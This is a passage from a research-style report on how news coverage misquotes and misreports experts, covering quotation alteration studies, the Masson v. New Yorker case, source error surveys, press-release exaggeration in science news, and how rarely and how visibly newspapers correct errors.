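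Lehrer attributed the changes to memory and considered most of them trivial. She explained that people can remember the exact words of about one clause at a time, then keep its meaning but lose the wording to make room for the next clause.

In 2005, Johnson Barella compared newspaper quotations with press conferences and speeches and found that one in five was verbatim. Haapanen reports this result in *Quoting Practices in Written Journalism* (2017) and adds that the writers Lehrer studied often changed the wording substantially, but rarely in a way that was incompatible with what the speaker had intended.

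Sources evidently do not report most changes to their quotations. If four in ten quotations are inexact, as in the debate coverage, about 78% of stories with three quotations would contain at least one that is inexact. But American sources reported a misquotation in only 21% of stories.

Haapanen, a linguist and former journalist, compared recordings of 17 interviews and three press conferences with the 21 Finnish articles based on them. Reporters very rarely left the wording unchanged. They joined remarks from different parts of an interview into one quotation, and some quotations contained phrases that had no counterpart on the recording.

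A reporter asked a painter of seascapes whether watercolours would be easier. She answered that she would tear through the paper, that watercolours did not suit her and that she had tried them long ago. The newspaper quoted her as saying, "I'm too temperamental. The paper would be torn with a single brushstroke." She had not called herself temperamental in that answer, but the reporter told Haapanen that the painter's sweeping gestures had influenced the wording.

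The article also left out the reporter's question, so the painter seems to have brought up watercolours herself. Haapanen calls this *monologisation*, and found that reporters almost always removed their own questions. In the same way, a researcher who concedes, when asked, that AI could kill everyone might appear to have volunteered the warning.

### Masson v. New Yorker

Janet Malcolm, a writer for the *New Yorker*, recorded more than 40 hours of interviews with Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives. After her article appeared in December 1983, Masson sued for libel over quotations that did not match the tapes. Malcolm replied that they had also talked when the recorder was off. She defended some tidying of speech too. Indiana University Media School's *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* reports that she called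 raw transcript "tape-recorderese".

As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm knew a defamatory statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a quotation's wording does not meet this standard unless it causes "a material change in the meaning".

Masson wanted a stricter rule, under which any change beyond grammar and syntax would make a quotation false. The Court rejected it because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct sentences, and because tidying can be distinguished from other changes only by its effect on meaning. The Court also rejected the lower courts' more lenient rule, which protected any "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said, because quotation marks indicate the speaker's words, not the writer's interpretation.

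The justices then compared six passages with the tapes:

| What Malcolm printed | What the tapes contain | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts treated Masson like an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
| He would make Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He praised its library, and elsewhere talked of great parties | Yes, but a closer question |
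| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" and wanted to return to his roots | No |
| He did not know why he had called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | He had said it because he believed it | Yes |
| He was, after Freud, "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | He said that "analysis stands or falls with me now" | Yes |
| Asked to keep silent because it was honourable, he was "the wrong man" | The request also held out saving face and perhaps getting his job back | Yes |

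The last passage distorts Masson's words more than it misquotes them. He did say "he had the wrong man", but Malcolm had cut the less noble reasons for silence, which made Masson seem to refuse to do the honourable thing. The Court observed that even an exact quotation can distort meaning when taken out of context.

The justices themselves altered a quotation. When Malcolm asked about the remark in the lecture, Masson's taped answer began "That it was, was true", which the Court printed as "[because] it was true". The rest of his answer supports the insertion, but the dispute was about whether Masson had given a reason, and the added word turned a garbled phrase into one.

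Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the test too lenient. He argued that a writer who knowingly prints words the speaker never said has published a known falsehood, and that a writer who is unsure of the words can leave out the quotation marks. White's rule would be easier to apply, but by Lehrer's figures it would count a great many harmless quotations as false.

Malcolm eventually won. The case went through two jury trials, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*. American Journalism Review reported that the second jury found two of five quotations false but decided that she had not recklessly falsified one and that the other was not defamatory.

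The test of meaning is a sensible standard for news about experts, but libel law will rarely help them, because a story can misstate a scientist's view without damaging the scientist's reputation. Finland's press council, which can act without proof of libel, has applied a similar standard. It tolerated a quotation that a reporter had assembled from two separate comments, but reprimanded a publication for giving the impression that an anonymous quotation came from a different person.

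### What sources, reporters and editors blame

Sources most often blame errors on the reporter's lack of understanding. They gave this reason for 26% of the American stories with errors and 27% of the Swiss ones, according to Porlezza and colleagues. Deadline pressure came second, at 19% and 23%. American sources were about twice as likely as Swiss ones to blame laziness or a failure to ask the right questions.

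Hardly any sources (0.9% in the United States and 1.7% in Switzerland) blamed errors on wrong information from a source. They may be understating their own role. A 2002 German study, summarised by Porlezza and colleagues, examined how news agencies used press releases and found that most of the factual errors were already in the releases.

In San Jose, Tillinghast asked 46 reporters and nine editors what typically causes errors:

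| Likely cause | Reporters | Editors |
|---|---|---|
| No time to get background | 81% | 33% |
| Not enough time to gather information | 66% | 56% |
| Editors cut too much | 56% | 33% |
| Reporters and sources misunderstand each other | 55% | 89% |
| Editors change the wording too much | 51% | 22% |
| Reporters are careless | 35% | 56% |
| Inaccurate paraphrasing | 32% | 78% |

Editors and reporters tended to blame each other. On quotations, they disagreed most about paraphrasing, which seven of the nine editors considered a likely cause of errors and two-thirds of the reporters did not. Editors see the copy but usually not the interview, so they may be guessing. But reporters denied every paraphrasing complaint in Tillinghast's examples, and some of those denials were weak.

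Reporters blamed themselves more for the particular errors they had admitted, naming their own carelessness as a probable cause of 68% of them. But most of these errors were factual, such as misspellings and wrong numbers, and carelessness explains those better than it explains a distorted position.

Among the San Jose sources who suggested a cause, 54% blamed haste. Tillinghast could partly check this because reporters at the afternoon paper had less than an hour to write 86% of their stories, compared with 16% at the morning paper. Sources did not mark appreciably more errors in stories written under greater deadline pressure. However, the afternoon reporters covered more of the specialised subjects in which sources found fewer errors, which could have hidden some effect of haste. Berry had earlier found that reporters with more time made fewer objective errors but more subjective ones,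 which suggests another explanation for the similar error counts.

Extra time does not always help, as with Malcolm, who had the tapes and no tight deadline. Haapanen's interviews with 11 of the Finnish journalists may explain why. They chose and reworded quotations mainly to suit the purpose of the article, and gave less weight to matching the recording. One wanted quotations "short and snappy" and sometimes placed them to suit the page layout. A reporter with another hour could use it to make the quotation fit the story better instead of checking the recording.

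## Are scientists and other experts misreported more than other sources?

The general surveys are weak evidence on this question because few of their sources were experts, only 11.6% in Maier's survey of 14 American newspapers and 24.5% in the Swiss one. Maier's overall error rate of 61% could therefore include a much higher rate for experts. For example, if experts had found errors in 80% of their stories, the rate for everyone else would have been 58.5%.

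Error rates look very high in studies that cover only science news. James Tankard and Michael Ryan surveyed scientists whose research had appeared in 20 newspapers over three months of 1972, and only 8.8% of them rated the story about their work free of errors. In a 1976 follow-up, Lynn Pulford asked scientists about 166 stories from nine Texas dailies, and 29.4% found no error. Both figures come from *Inaccuracy in Health Research News* (Chang, 2013), a Taiwanese study that also reviews earlier work. Tillinghast put the average for specialised news, including science, at 2.16 to 6.2 errors per story, compared with 0.75 to 1.5 for general news.

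### The length of the checklist

Much of this gap probably comes from the questionnaires. According to Guthrie's *Attitudes of Oak Ridge (Martin Marietta Energy Systems, Inc.) Scientists and Engineers* (1992), Tankard and Ryan gave scientists a list of 42 kinds of error, from missing information about the method to misspelt scientific terms. Researchers who surveyed general news had settled on about 14 kinds, by Tillinghast's count. Pulford's list was also shorter than Tankard and Ryan's.

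Checking a story against a longer list of possible errors turns up more of them. Suppose each item has a 5.6% chance of applying to a story, independently of the others. With 42 items, about 9% of stories would have no error, as in Tankard and Ryan's survey. With 14 items, about 45% would have none, so the error rate would be 55%, well within the range for general news.

Chang gives the rates for nine of Tankard and Ryan's 42 faults. If those nine had been independent, only about 10% of stories would have been free of all of them. The faults must therefore have clustered, with some stories containing many. When faults cluster, shortening the list makes fewer additional stories count as error-free, so 55% is probably too low an estimate, but a shorter list would still have produced a lower error rate.

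The checklist doesn't explain the whole difference between the two surveys of scientists, because Pulford's scientists also marked the same faults less often. In Pulford's survey, 21.7% complained that the story left out information about their method, compared with 35.2% in Tankard and Ryan's, and 11.9% complained that it presented speculation as fact, compared with 20.2%. Either Pulford's Texas stories were better or the scientists judging them were more lenient.

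The wording of the question matters even more. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor and colleagues asked 73 scientists whether the articles that quoted them were accurate, and 94.5% said yes, according to *Information flows affecting coverage of medical research in the UK quality press*. This is compatible with Tankard and Ryan's 8.8%, because a scientist can consider an article accurate on the whole and still tick a box for a missing detail.

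Comparing one fault at a time avoids most of the problem. The table sets Tankard and Ryan's scientists beside the general samples.

| Fault | Maier, all sources | Swiss survey, all sources | Tankard and Ryan, scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% | 35.2% (method), 33.7% (results) |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 26.5% | between 30.6% and 33.7% |
| Headline wrong or misleading | 14.7% | 26.6% | 30.6% |

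The range for misquotation is an inference. Misquotation was the third most common fault Tankard and Ryan found, so its rate must lie between those for missing results and misleading headlines.

Scientists marked each of these faults more often than American sources in general did. The gap is widest for headlines, at about two to one, but a headline can be misleading without being wrong, so some of that gap comes from the surveys' different wording. The two American surveys were also three decades apart. Still, the differences are much smaller than the number of errors per story would suggest. The Swiss sources, most of whom were not experts, complained nearly as often as the scientists.

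Scientists may also be stricter judges. In *A Question of Quality* (Salomone, Greenberg and colleagues, 1990), scientists, officials, industry representatives and environmental advocates rated news stories about environmental risks, and the scientists gave the lowest ratings for quality. A scientist would probably have more complaints than a mayor about an equally faulty story.

### Comparing the story with the paper

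A researcher can check a news story against the published paper instead of relying on the scientist's opinion of the story. Eleanor Singer did this with American stories about hazards such as diseases, accidents and pollution. For *Reporting on Risk*, Singer and Endreny (1994) monitored 15 news outlets for four months in 1984, and some of them for four weeks in 1960. From a sample of 1,275 stories, they compared those that cited a published research report with the report itself.

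Two-fifths of these stories contained at least one statement that differed substantially from the paper. NBC News said that researchers had studied 133 men who suffered massive heart attacks while exercising, but only nine of them had been exercising at the time. One story gave the wrong reference, so the paper could not be found.

Singer found only 7.1% of the stories free of any kind of fault. Kua, Reder and Grossel (2004), in *Science in the news*, quote her figures for the most common faults: 60% of stories left out qualifying statements, 48% did not discuss the method, 45% changed the emphasis and 36% overgeneralised the results. The sample was probably small. Most of the percentages that Chang quotes from Singer to two decimal places are multiples of 1/42, which suggests a sample of 42 stories or a multiple of 42.

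Counting omissions as errors makes these rates hard to interpret, since any newspaper story leaves out most of a scientific paper. Chang's own study shows how much this choice affects the error rate. Two coders compared 224 health stories from four Taiwanese newspaper groups with the original papers, looking for mistakes and omissions in when, where, how and on whom the researchers had collected their data. At least one of these four details was missing from 93% of the stories, but only 31 stories (14%) got one wrong.

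Some omissions matter much more than others. The coders also marked a story down for leaving out the paper's year of publication, as 69% of the stories did, though this probably mattered to few readers. But about half of the stories didn't specify the subjects of the research, and readers need to know whether a treatment worked in people or in mice. Errors may also have been more common than 14%, because Chang had to drop 213 stories whose original papers couldn't be traced or weren't full research articles.

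Chang then mailed the stories to the scientists who had done the research and received 127 usable replies. Two more scientists declined to rate the stories because they knew the reporters. The questionnaire asked about six kinds of misinterpretation, separately for the headline and the text:

| Fault | In the headline | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated facts | 33% | 33% |
| Wrong inference, usually about causes | 35% | 35% |
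| Speculation presented as fact | 29% | 28% |
| Too much weight on the most unusual result | 35% | 27% |
| Findings overgeneralised | 38% | 36% |
| Emphasis changed | 34% | 31% |

The scientists also gave each story an overall mark for accuracy. The mistakes and omissions that coders found explained 9% of the variation in these marks, and the misinterpretations that the scientists ticked explained a further 54%. Wrong inferences, overgeneralised findings and an overplayed result in the text lowered the marks most clearly. The 54% is probably inflated, because the same scientist ticked the misinterpretations and gave the overall mark.

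A study of genetics news found much less to fault. Timothy Caulfield, a health law researcher at the University of Alberta, had started to believe scientists' frequent complaints about the media. He and a team of coders with scientific backgrounds checked 627 newspaper articles against the 111 papers they reported, looking for technical errors and exaggerated claims. They found problems in only 11% of the articles, Dolgin reports in *The media monitor*.

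Chang's review cites the same research, published by Caulfield and Tania Bubela in 2004, as finding only 18% of stories free of errors. But Caulfield and Bubela concluded that most of the articles conveyed the research accurately, so the 18% is more likely the share of stories with technical errors. Caulfield also asked a narrower question than Singer, who counted a missing qualifier or method as a fault.

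### Where exaggeration enters

Reporters often learn about a study from a press release. Chang cites a 1998 analysis of 142 news stories about medical journal articles, in which 84% of the stories had started with a release from the journal. If a release overstates a paper's findings, a reporter who repeats it accurately will misstate the paper.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, measured how often this happens. They collected 462 releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the original papers and 668 news stories. They then looked for three kinds of claim that went further than the paper: advice to readers, statements about cause, and conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells. The Psychologist gives the share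 of news stories that contained each exaggeration, depending on whether the release did:

| Exaggeration | Release exaggerated | Release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% |
| Cause | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 86% | 10% |

Overall, the news stories were hardly worse than the press releases. Advice was exaggerated in 36% of the stories and about 40% of the releases, and causes were overstated in 39% of the stories and about a third of the releases, according to *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a German analysis of medical news. Together with the table, these rates suggest that about seven in ten of the news stories with exaggerated advice or causes followed a release that had already exaggerated.

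This does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who overstates a finding to the press office may also overstate it to a reporter, and everyone may be tempted to exaggerate some findings. Still, the three large differences are all in the same direction, and the obvious explanation is that reporters copied the releases.

In coverage of one cancer study, the emphasis shifted from several genes to one, and the shift began in the press release. In 2000 *Nature* published a paper on genes that help skin cancer spread. The paper described several genes that were more active in spreading cells, singled out one called RhoC, and recommended its method for finding families of genes, "not just single genes". Kua and colleagues traced how the finding was reported. The release from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened with the discovery of "a single gene",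 and *USA Today* then reported that researchers had found "a gene" that prompts cancer cells to stray. Neither statement was false, since the paper did give RhoC an essential role.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the link. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), by the same group, examined 534 releases about papers in journals such as the *Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. Exaggeration was less common in these releases, with unsupported advice in 23% and unsupported causal claims in 21%, but news stories were still more likely to exaggerate when the releases did. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), by Bratton, Adams and colleagues, repeated the original design with British university releases from 2014 and 2015. Earlier results also suggested that exaggerated releases did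 not attract more coverage, so press officers may gain little by exaggerating.

Press offices may have become more careful after the 2014 paper. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share of releases that overstated causes fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015. This change could be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%) and the corresponding fall in news stories was not statistically significant.

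News written for experts seems to exaggerate too. The German analysis found similar exaggeration in medical news on the website of the official journal for German physicians, where articles made causal claims from studies that had shown only associations.

The science writer Ed Yong argued that journalists should take full responsibility for what they print, even when the error started with a scientist or a press office. That is a reasonable rule for a newsroom, but anyone measuring how often the news misstates experts has to separate the errors journalists introduce from the ones they repeat. A scientist who approved an exaggerated press release has little ground to complain when a newspaper repeats it. Studies that check stories against the scientific paper count that story as wrong, but a survey of sources might not.

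### What scientists think of their own coverage

Most scientists who deal with reporters seem content with the result. Hans Peter Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,354 researchers in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States for a 2008 paper in *Science*. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 57% called their latest media appearance mostly positive and only 6% were unhappy with it. They generally felt that reporters had portrayed their work accurately and explained it well.

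Almost two-thirds of these researchers had given at least one interview in the previous three years, and almost half of those had given more than five, according to *Scientists' contacts with media mostly positive, survey reveals* (CORDIS). Forschungszentrum Jülich, the German research centre that led the survey, chose people with at least two recent publications in epidemiology or stem-cell research, so the sample was not limited to scientists who liked publicity.

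The 57% measures scientists' satisfaction rather than accuracy. An interview can be pleasant and help a career even if the story contains a mistake, and respondents did not have to reread the article with a checklist, as Chang's scientists did. But a scientist whose views a newspaper had seriously misstated would be unlikely to call the experience mostly positive, so the survey is good evidence that serious misstatement is uncommon in these two fields.

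National Geographic's *Scientists heart journalists* questioned whether researchers in other fields would be as happy. It noted that epidemiologists were as satisfied as stem-cell researchers, although the news seems prone to spectacular misreadings of epidemiology. It also suggested that science news has a bad reputation because many blogs pick apart careless stories and few celebrate good ones.

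Scientists seem to judge science news in general more harshly than news about themselves. In Tichenor's study, 58.9% of the scientists called science news generally accurate, but nearly all approved of the articles that quoted them. In Tankard and Ryan's survey, 82.4% agreed that headlines on science stories were often misleading, but only 30.6% marked the headline on their own story as misleading. The two answers are compatible if "often" means about a third of the time. But people who read about the worst cases may well overestimate how common those cases are.

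Another explanation is that scientists disagree. *Information flows* argues that scientists who have helped with a story will usually find their own view in it, whereas a story about someone else's work may favour a rival view. But Sharon Dunwoody and Byron Scott found in 1982 that scientists were more critical of coverage of their own specialty than of other science, which does not fit this explanation well. Specialists can spot mistakes that outsiders would miss, and may also object to harmless simplifications.

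Newer surveys that send scientists the stories about their own work are hard to find. Researchers have recently tended to study the stories themselves instead. For example, *Reporting on Science as an Ongoing Process (or Not)* (2020) analysed 163 pieces of science reporting in three prominent newspapers and found that they focused more on results than on how scientists had reached them. So it is unclear whether scientists are still as satisfied as they were in 2008.

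### Which subjects fare worst

A specialised subject does not necessarily lead to more errors. The San Jose sources described earlier found fewer errors in specialist stories than in general news. Tillinghast suggested that sources and reporters have a similar view of what matters in well-defined subjects such as education and transport. They probably also share a vocabulary, unlike a geneticist and a general reporter.

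Findings with conditions attached seem to be misreported most. Missing qualifiers topped Singer's list of faults, and overgeneralised findings topped Chang's. The risk is probably highest when the true claim is easily confused with a simpler, more exciting one, as when a study finds a correlation and readers want to know whether there is a causal link. Sumner and colleagues found that universities often turn correlation into causation before any reporter is involved.

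Risks are also hard to report. Singer and Endreny found that stories about hazards usually described particular events and the harm they had done, and seldom gave the probability of harm. They doubted this would improve, because the rules of journalism don't require a reporter covering an industrial accident to say how likely another one is. A story may therefore quote an expert correctly and still leave out the expert's main point, if that point is a probability.

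Accuracy may also depend on how much freedom reporters have to rewrite. In Singer and Endreny's sample, bylined stories were more likely than anonymous ones to omit or alter something, and wire-service stories had the fewest statements that differed substantially from the research. A reporter who adds more interpretation has more chances to make mistakes. The sample was small, though, and named reporters may have covered harder subjects.

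Most of these studies could not detect when a story misrepresented how much experts disagree. Singer and Endreny point out that reporters more often combine findings from many scientists than report a single paper, and that they tend to present opposing positions without telling readers which one the evidence favours. If nine researchers in ten hold one view, a story that quotes one scientist from each side can make the field look evenly split, even though both scientists could check their quotations and find nothing wrong.

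## How often are errors corrected?

Ten American newspapers published corrections for only about one in fifty of the stories in which sources had marked a factual error. Scott Maier calculated this by searching the ten newspapers, which were among the 22 he and Philip Meyer had surveyed, for corrections of those stories. A *correction* is a published notice that a story was wrong, so an unmarked change to the text does not count. Slate described the study in 2007, and Maier later gave the main figures in Nieman Reports.

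| Stage | Stories |
|---|---|
| Researchers sent the story to a source | 3,600 |
| Source replied | about 2,480 |
| Source marked at least one objective error | 1,220 |
| Source told the newspaper | 130 |
| Newspaper then published a correction | 4 |

The newspapers also corrected 19 stories whose main source had not complained. That makes 23 in all, or 1.9% of the 1,220. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

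Maier wrote only that the 130 sources had informed the newspaper of errors, though Slate reported that they had asked for corrections. Some may have mentioned the mistake to a reporter without requesting a correction. Telling the newspaper made little difference. Newspapers corrected 3.1% of the stories whose source had told them of an error and 1.7% of the others, and a gap this large would occur by chance more than one time in five.

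Stray's figure of about 3% for all errors seems to be the correction rate for stories whose source had complained. The rate for individual errors could be below 1%, because sources marked 2,615 errors in the 1,220 stories and a correction may fix only one of a story's errors.

Maier assumed that the sources were right, but in San Jose, reporters accepted only 46% of the factual errors that sources claimed. Even if only 46% of Maier's 1,220 stories contained a real error, and all 23 corrections were to those stories, the newspapers would have corrected just 4% of them.

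Journalists tend to think they do much better than this. Maier cites surveys in which most American editors and reporters said a correction "always" follows a detected error. Whitney's 1986 study of twelve newspapers, which Brookings quotes, also concluded that most papers correct the errors they find. Editors could sincerely believe this if they count a complaint as a detected error only once the reporter agrees with it. Sometimes nobody deals with the complaint. In 2009 the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman, Andy Alexander, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004.

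The number of corrections a news outlet publishes is a poor guide to its accuracy. The *New York Times* averaged one a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting complaints by telephone and email. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The new policy, rather than a rise in errors, presumably explains most of that increase.

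### Why sources stay silent

Maier asked the sources who had not sought a correction why they hadn't. Many considered the error too small to bother with, which is understandable if it was a wrong age or job title. Others thought a correction would do little to set the record straight, or feared that the newspaper would punish them for complaining. Their pessimism had some basis, since 126 of the 130 sources who did seek a correction didn't get one. According to Newswatch, Maier also suggested that some people may not have known whom to contact, though nearly all the newspapers routinely invited readers to report mistakes.

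A correction can also spread the error. Appelman and Hettinga, in *Errors, Requests, Apologies…*, quote a warning that a correction "can sometimes attract more attention than the original error". If a scientist asks a newspaper to state that she did not predict a disaster, the correction may introduce the supposed prediction to people who missed the story.

Prominent people may be more likely to get a correction. Emerson Stone, a former CBS News executive whom Brookings quotes, wrote that broadcasters seldom volunteer a correction and usually wait until the error is too conspicuous to ignore, the public makes a fuss or "someone important" complains. Maier could not tell whether newspapers corrected errors more often for experienced sources, because 23 corrections were too few to compare.

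Some people complain in public instead. In 1969 a student newspaper article about the use of new scientific knowledge said "preferably a political control" when it should have said "preferably apolitical control". Gerald Rea wrote to complain that the mistake completely changed the article's viewpoint. The newspaper printed his letter without a reply or a correction. Appelman and Hettinga found 95 corrections in the newspaper's surviving archives, which cover most of the 50 years to 2019.

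Sources who find errors generally still trust the newspaper, but the more numerous and serious the errors are, the less they trust it and the less willing they are to help it again. The table gives the correlations from Porlezza and colleagues.

| Measure of error | Trust in newspaper, US | Trust in newspaper, Swiss | Willingness to help again, US | Willingness to help again, Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
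| Number of errors | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Severity of factual errors | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Severity of subjective errors | −0.41 | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.15 |

These correlations are modest. Even the strongest, −0.48, accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in trust, and the distrust may have come first. In both countries, trust fell most clearly with the severity of subjective errors, the kind newspapers are least likely to correct.

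### Complaints about judgement

Maier left subjective errors out of his follow-up, so their correction rate is unknown, but it is probably close to zero. Newspapers don't correct errors they don't accept, and the San Jose reporters in Tillinghast's study accepted only 5% of subjective complaints, which included misquotations.

Editors usually decide what to correct, and they may be more sympathetic than reporters to a source's complaint, since most of the San Jose editors blamed errors partly on inaccurate paraphrasing. But an editor who did not hear the interview will probably ask the reporter what the source said, and the reporter may well deny the mistake.

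The usual correction does not suit these complaints either. It replaces one checkable statement with another, such as a wrong age with the right one, but a story with the wrong emphasis might need a new opening and a different headline. Corrections also tend to explain very little. Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University examined 600 corrections from 70 newspapers. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007) reports that only 30% specified when the error had happened and very few described how.

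Misquoted experts probably have the best chance of getting a correction if they point to a specific missing word, because the San Jose reporters admitted to dropping qualifiers more readily than to paraphrasing badly.

### Corrections online

A news website can correct a story within minutes and attach a note explaining the change, but many change the text without a note. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Dodging the Memory Hole 2016*, a *New York Times* editor named Corbett said of revising stories during the day, "That's not a rare thing. That's what we do." Corbett saw little reason to mark changes other than corrections, because most readers don't care about earlier versions. *NewsEdits* (2022) collected 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 outlets.

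News websites often change articles without marking the change, even when it alters the meaning. In *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues downloaded 608,723 articles from 17 news websites over nine months and later found that the text of 27% had changed. About 40% of the changed articles carried some notice of an update, often just the word "updated". On average, fewer than 5% had a note describing what had changed.

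Outlets varied widely around the average. CNN explained changes in 25% of its changed articles, Fox News in 10%, the *Washington Post* in 2.4%, and the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* in 0.7% each. The median for the 17 websites was 1.2%.

These percentages include more than corrections. Most changes probably add news or tidy the wording, and some of the notes announce a new development instead of admitting a mistake. To find out how many changes affected the meaning, the researchers gave a language model 500 changed paragraphs from each website. At most websites, 15% to 25% of the new paragraphs did not follow from the old ones. In one article, the *New York Times* first reported that Russian officials were moving 60,000 people to the western side of the Dnipro river, and later changed this to the eastern side.

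News sites also change headlines after publication. *Verba Volant, Scripta Volant* (Guo, Kondracki and colleagues, 2022) tracked 411,070 articles for six months and found that 7.5% got a new headline. More than 90% of the changes came within ten hours of publication, but most sharing on Twitter also happened in those hours. Even if someone got a headline changed the same afternoon, most of its readers could already have seen the original.

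Craig Silverman, who has written a book about newspaper corrections, calls the silent removal of errors "scrubbing" and considers it a cover-up. Corbett's defence is reasonable for a new detail in a developing story. It is weaker when a newspaper corrects its account of an expert's position, because earlier readers are left with the wrong version and the expert has no published correction to show them.

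Even when a newspaper adds a correction note, it can come days after the story. The *New York Times* published a story about Hillary Clinton's email account on 23 July 2015 and added correction notes on 25 and 26 July, after changing the story several times. Readers had to return to the story to learn of the corrections (*Los Angeles Times*, 2015).

Copies of a story in outside databases may never be corrected. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Cosgrove, Norelli and Putnam checked how four large database companies handled well-known cases of plagiarism and fabrication in the press. In most cases, the companies had not attached corrections to the original stories. The ten newspapers in Maier's study did better with their own archives, which included nearly all the printed corrections.

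It is unclear how often uncorrected copies of news stories survive online. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 1,764 officially corrected passages of European Union law and found that about 7% still appeared in their wrong form on web pages, mostly outside EU websites. The rate for news could be quite different, because legal texts tend to be copied exactly, while news outlets often rewrite each other's stories.

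Nobody appears to have repeated Maier's calculation for online news. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) found little research on digital corrections, and the later studies of how articles change count edits rather than errors. Calculating a correction rate requires a count of errors, which would mean asking sources again.

### Do readers see and believe corrections?

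People who see a retraction mostly believe it. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 people a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for Islamic State. They adapted the post from a real story that the CBC and the *New York Times* had retracted. The participants then saw a second feed, which contained a retraction from the CBC, a post by someone else questioning the story, both or neither.

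Among those who saw neither the other person's doubts nor the retraction, 63% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the doubts and 19% of those who saw only the retraction. The retraction lowered trust in the CBC by only 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Relative to the normal spread of answers, its effect on belief was more than seven times as large as its effect on trust.

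The experiment suggests that an expert's complaint on social media will persuade far fewer people than an admission by the news outlet, since the expert is in the position of the person who questioned the story. The comparison is imperfect, because that person only asked why the outlets had published such an unreliable source, while an expert who writes "I never said this" is more definite and knows the facts first-hand. Surprisingly, participants who saw both the critical post and the retraction changed their minds less than those who saw only the retraction, perhaps because the vaguer critical post confused them.

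Few people seem to come across retractions in ordinary life. In a preliminary survey, Freitag and colleagues asked 253 people which outlets had made a prominent retraction in the past year. Only six picked the *New York Times* and then identified the retraction's subject from a list. Most of the others had probably never heard the retracted podcast, so the survey does not show how many of its listeners missed the retraction. If only one in ten readers of a false story saw its retraction, and the experiment's figures applied, belief among all its readers would fall from 63% to about 59%.

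The experiment used one unfamiliar story, retracted its central claim and measured beliefs immediately. A note that restores a missing "may" to a quotation could have a much smaller effect.

The loss of trust gives news outlets a reason not to correct errors, although people tell researchers that they value outlets that admit mistakes. Freitag and colleagues describe an earlier Swedish experiment in which adding a correction about the cost of a water park to a news story did not change how much readers trusted the story. Porlezza and colleagues point out that an individual reporter who corrects every mistake may also look less reliable than a colleague who corrects none.

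### Checking with sources before publication

Reporters could prevent some errors by reading quotations back to the source or showing the source a draft. They could also publish a transcript, so that anyone can compare the story with the interview. Controlled tests of these methods are hard to find, but the source surveys give some idea of what showing drafts could achieve, because the sources mark up the published story much as they would a draft.

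In San Jose, sources claimed 200 errors in 270 stories, excluding headlines, and reporters accepted about 44 of them. If the sources had seen drafts and the reporters had reacted the same way, the reporters would have fixed those 44 errors before publication. They might have agreed to more changes, since altering a draft is less embarrassing than admitting a published error. But they would also have had to refuse about 156 requests, more than one for every two stories.

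Those refusals are central to journalists' objection to showing drafts. A source who sees a draft may demand a kinder emphasis, withdraw a true but awkward remark or try to stop publication. The San Jose church leader would presumably have asked the reporter to remove the former members' accounts. Checking also takes time, and the reporters at the San Jose afternoon paper had little.

The objection is weaker when a scientist is explaining a finding than when a politician is answering an accusation. But scientists have interests too, and some would use the chance to remove a rival's criticism. A reporter can reduce the risk by sending a scientist only the passages that describe their work and saying beforehand that they may point out errors but not veto anything.

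Reading quotations back gives the source less influence over the rest of the story. It can also catch mistakes that a recording would not. The San Jose physician might have added "in proportion" if he had heard his sentence about babies' heads again. But the method can't catch errors in a headline that an editor writes later, and a source who hears only the quotation may not realise that the reporter has removed the question or changed the context.

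A transcript shows the questions and the context, but readers have to look for it. Public transcripts may also make quotations more exact. Adrienne Lehrer found that reporters covering the 1984 presidential debates altered far fewer quotations than the Arizona writers did, but this is weak evidence because the writers and publications also differed. Janet Malcolm's complaint about "tape-recorderese" is fair, since raw speech can make a sensible person look confused. Reporters would also have to remove confidential remarks, and some sources would speak less freely if they knew every word would appear.

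The clearest claim that newsrooms can prevent errors comes from Maier, who wrote in Nieman Reports that error rates "fall markedly" when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes, though he gave no figures there. To hold people accountable, a newsroom has to count its errors, and Stray proposed that newsrooms check a random sample of their own stories, perhaps two a day. A newsroom that published 1,000 stories a month and checked 60 of them would know its monthly error rate to within about 12 percentage points, enough to notice a large improvement.

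Rechecking a story against the reporter's notes gives sources no control over it, so it avoids the main objection to sharing drafts. But a reporter who has misunderstood an expert can check every sentence this way and find nothing wrong, and sources most often blame errors on a lack of understanding.

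## What do AI experts say about catastrophe, and how are surveys of them reported?

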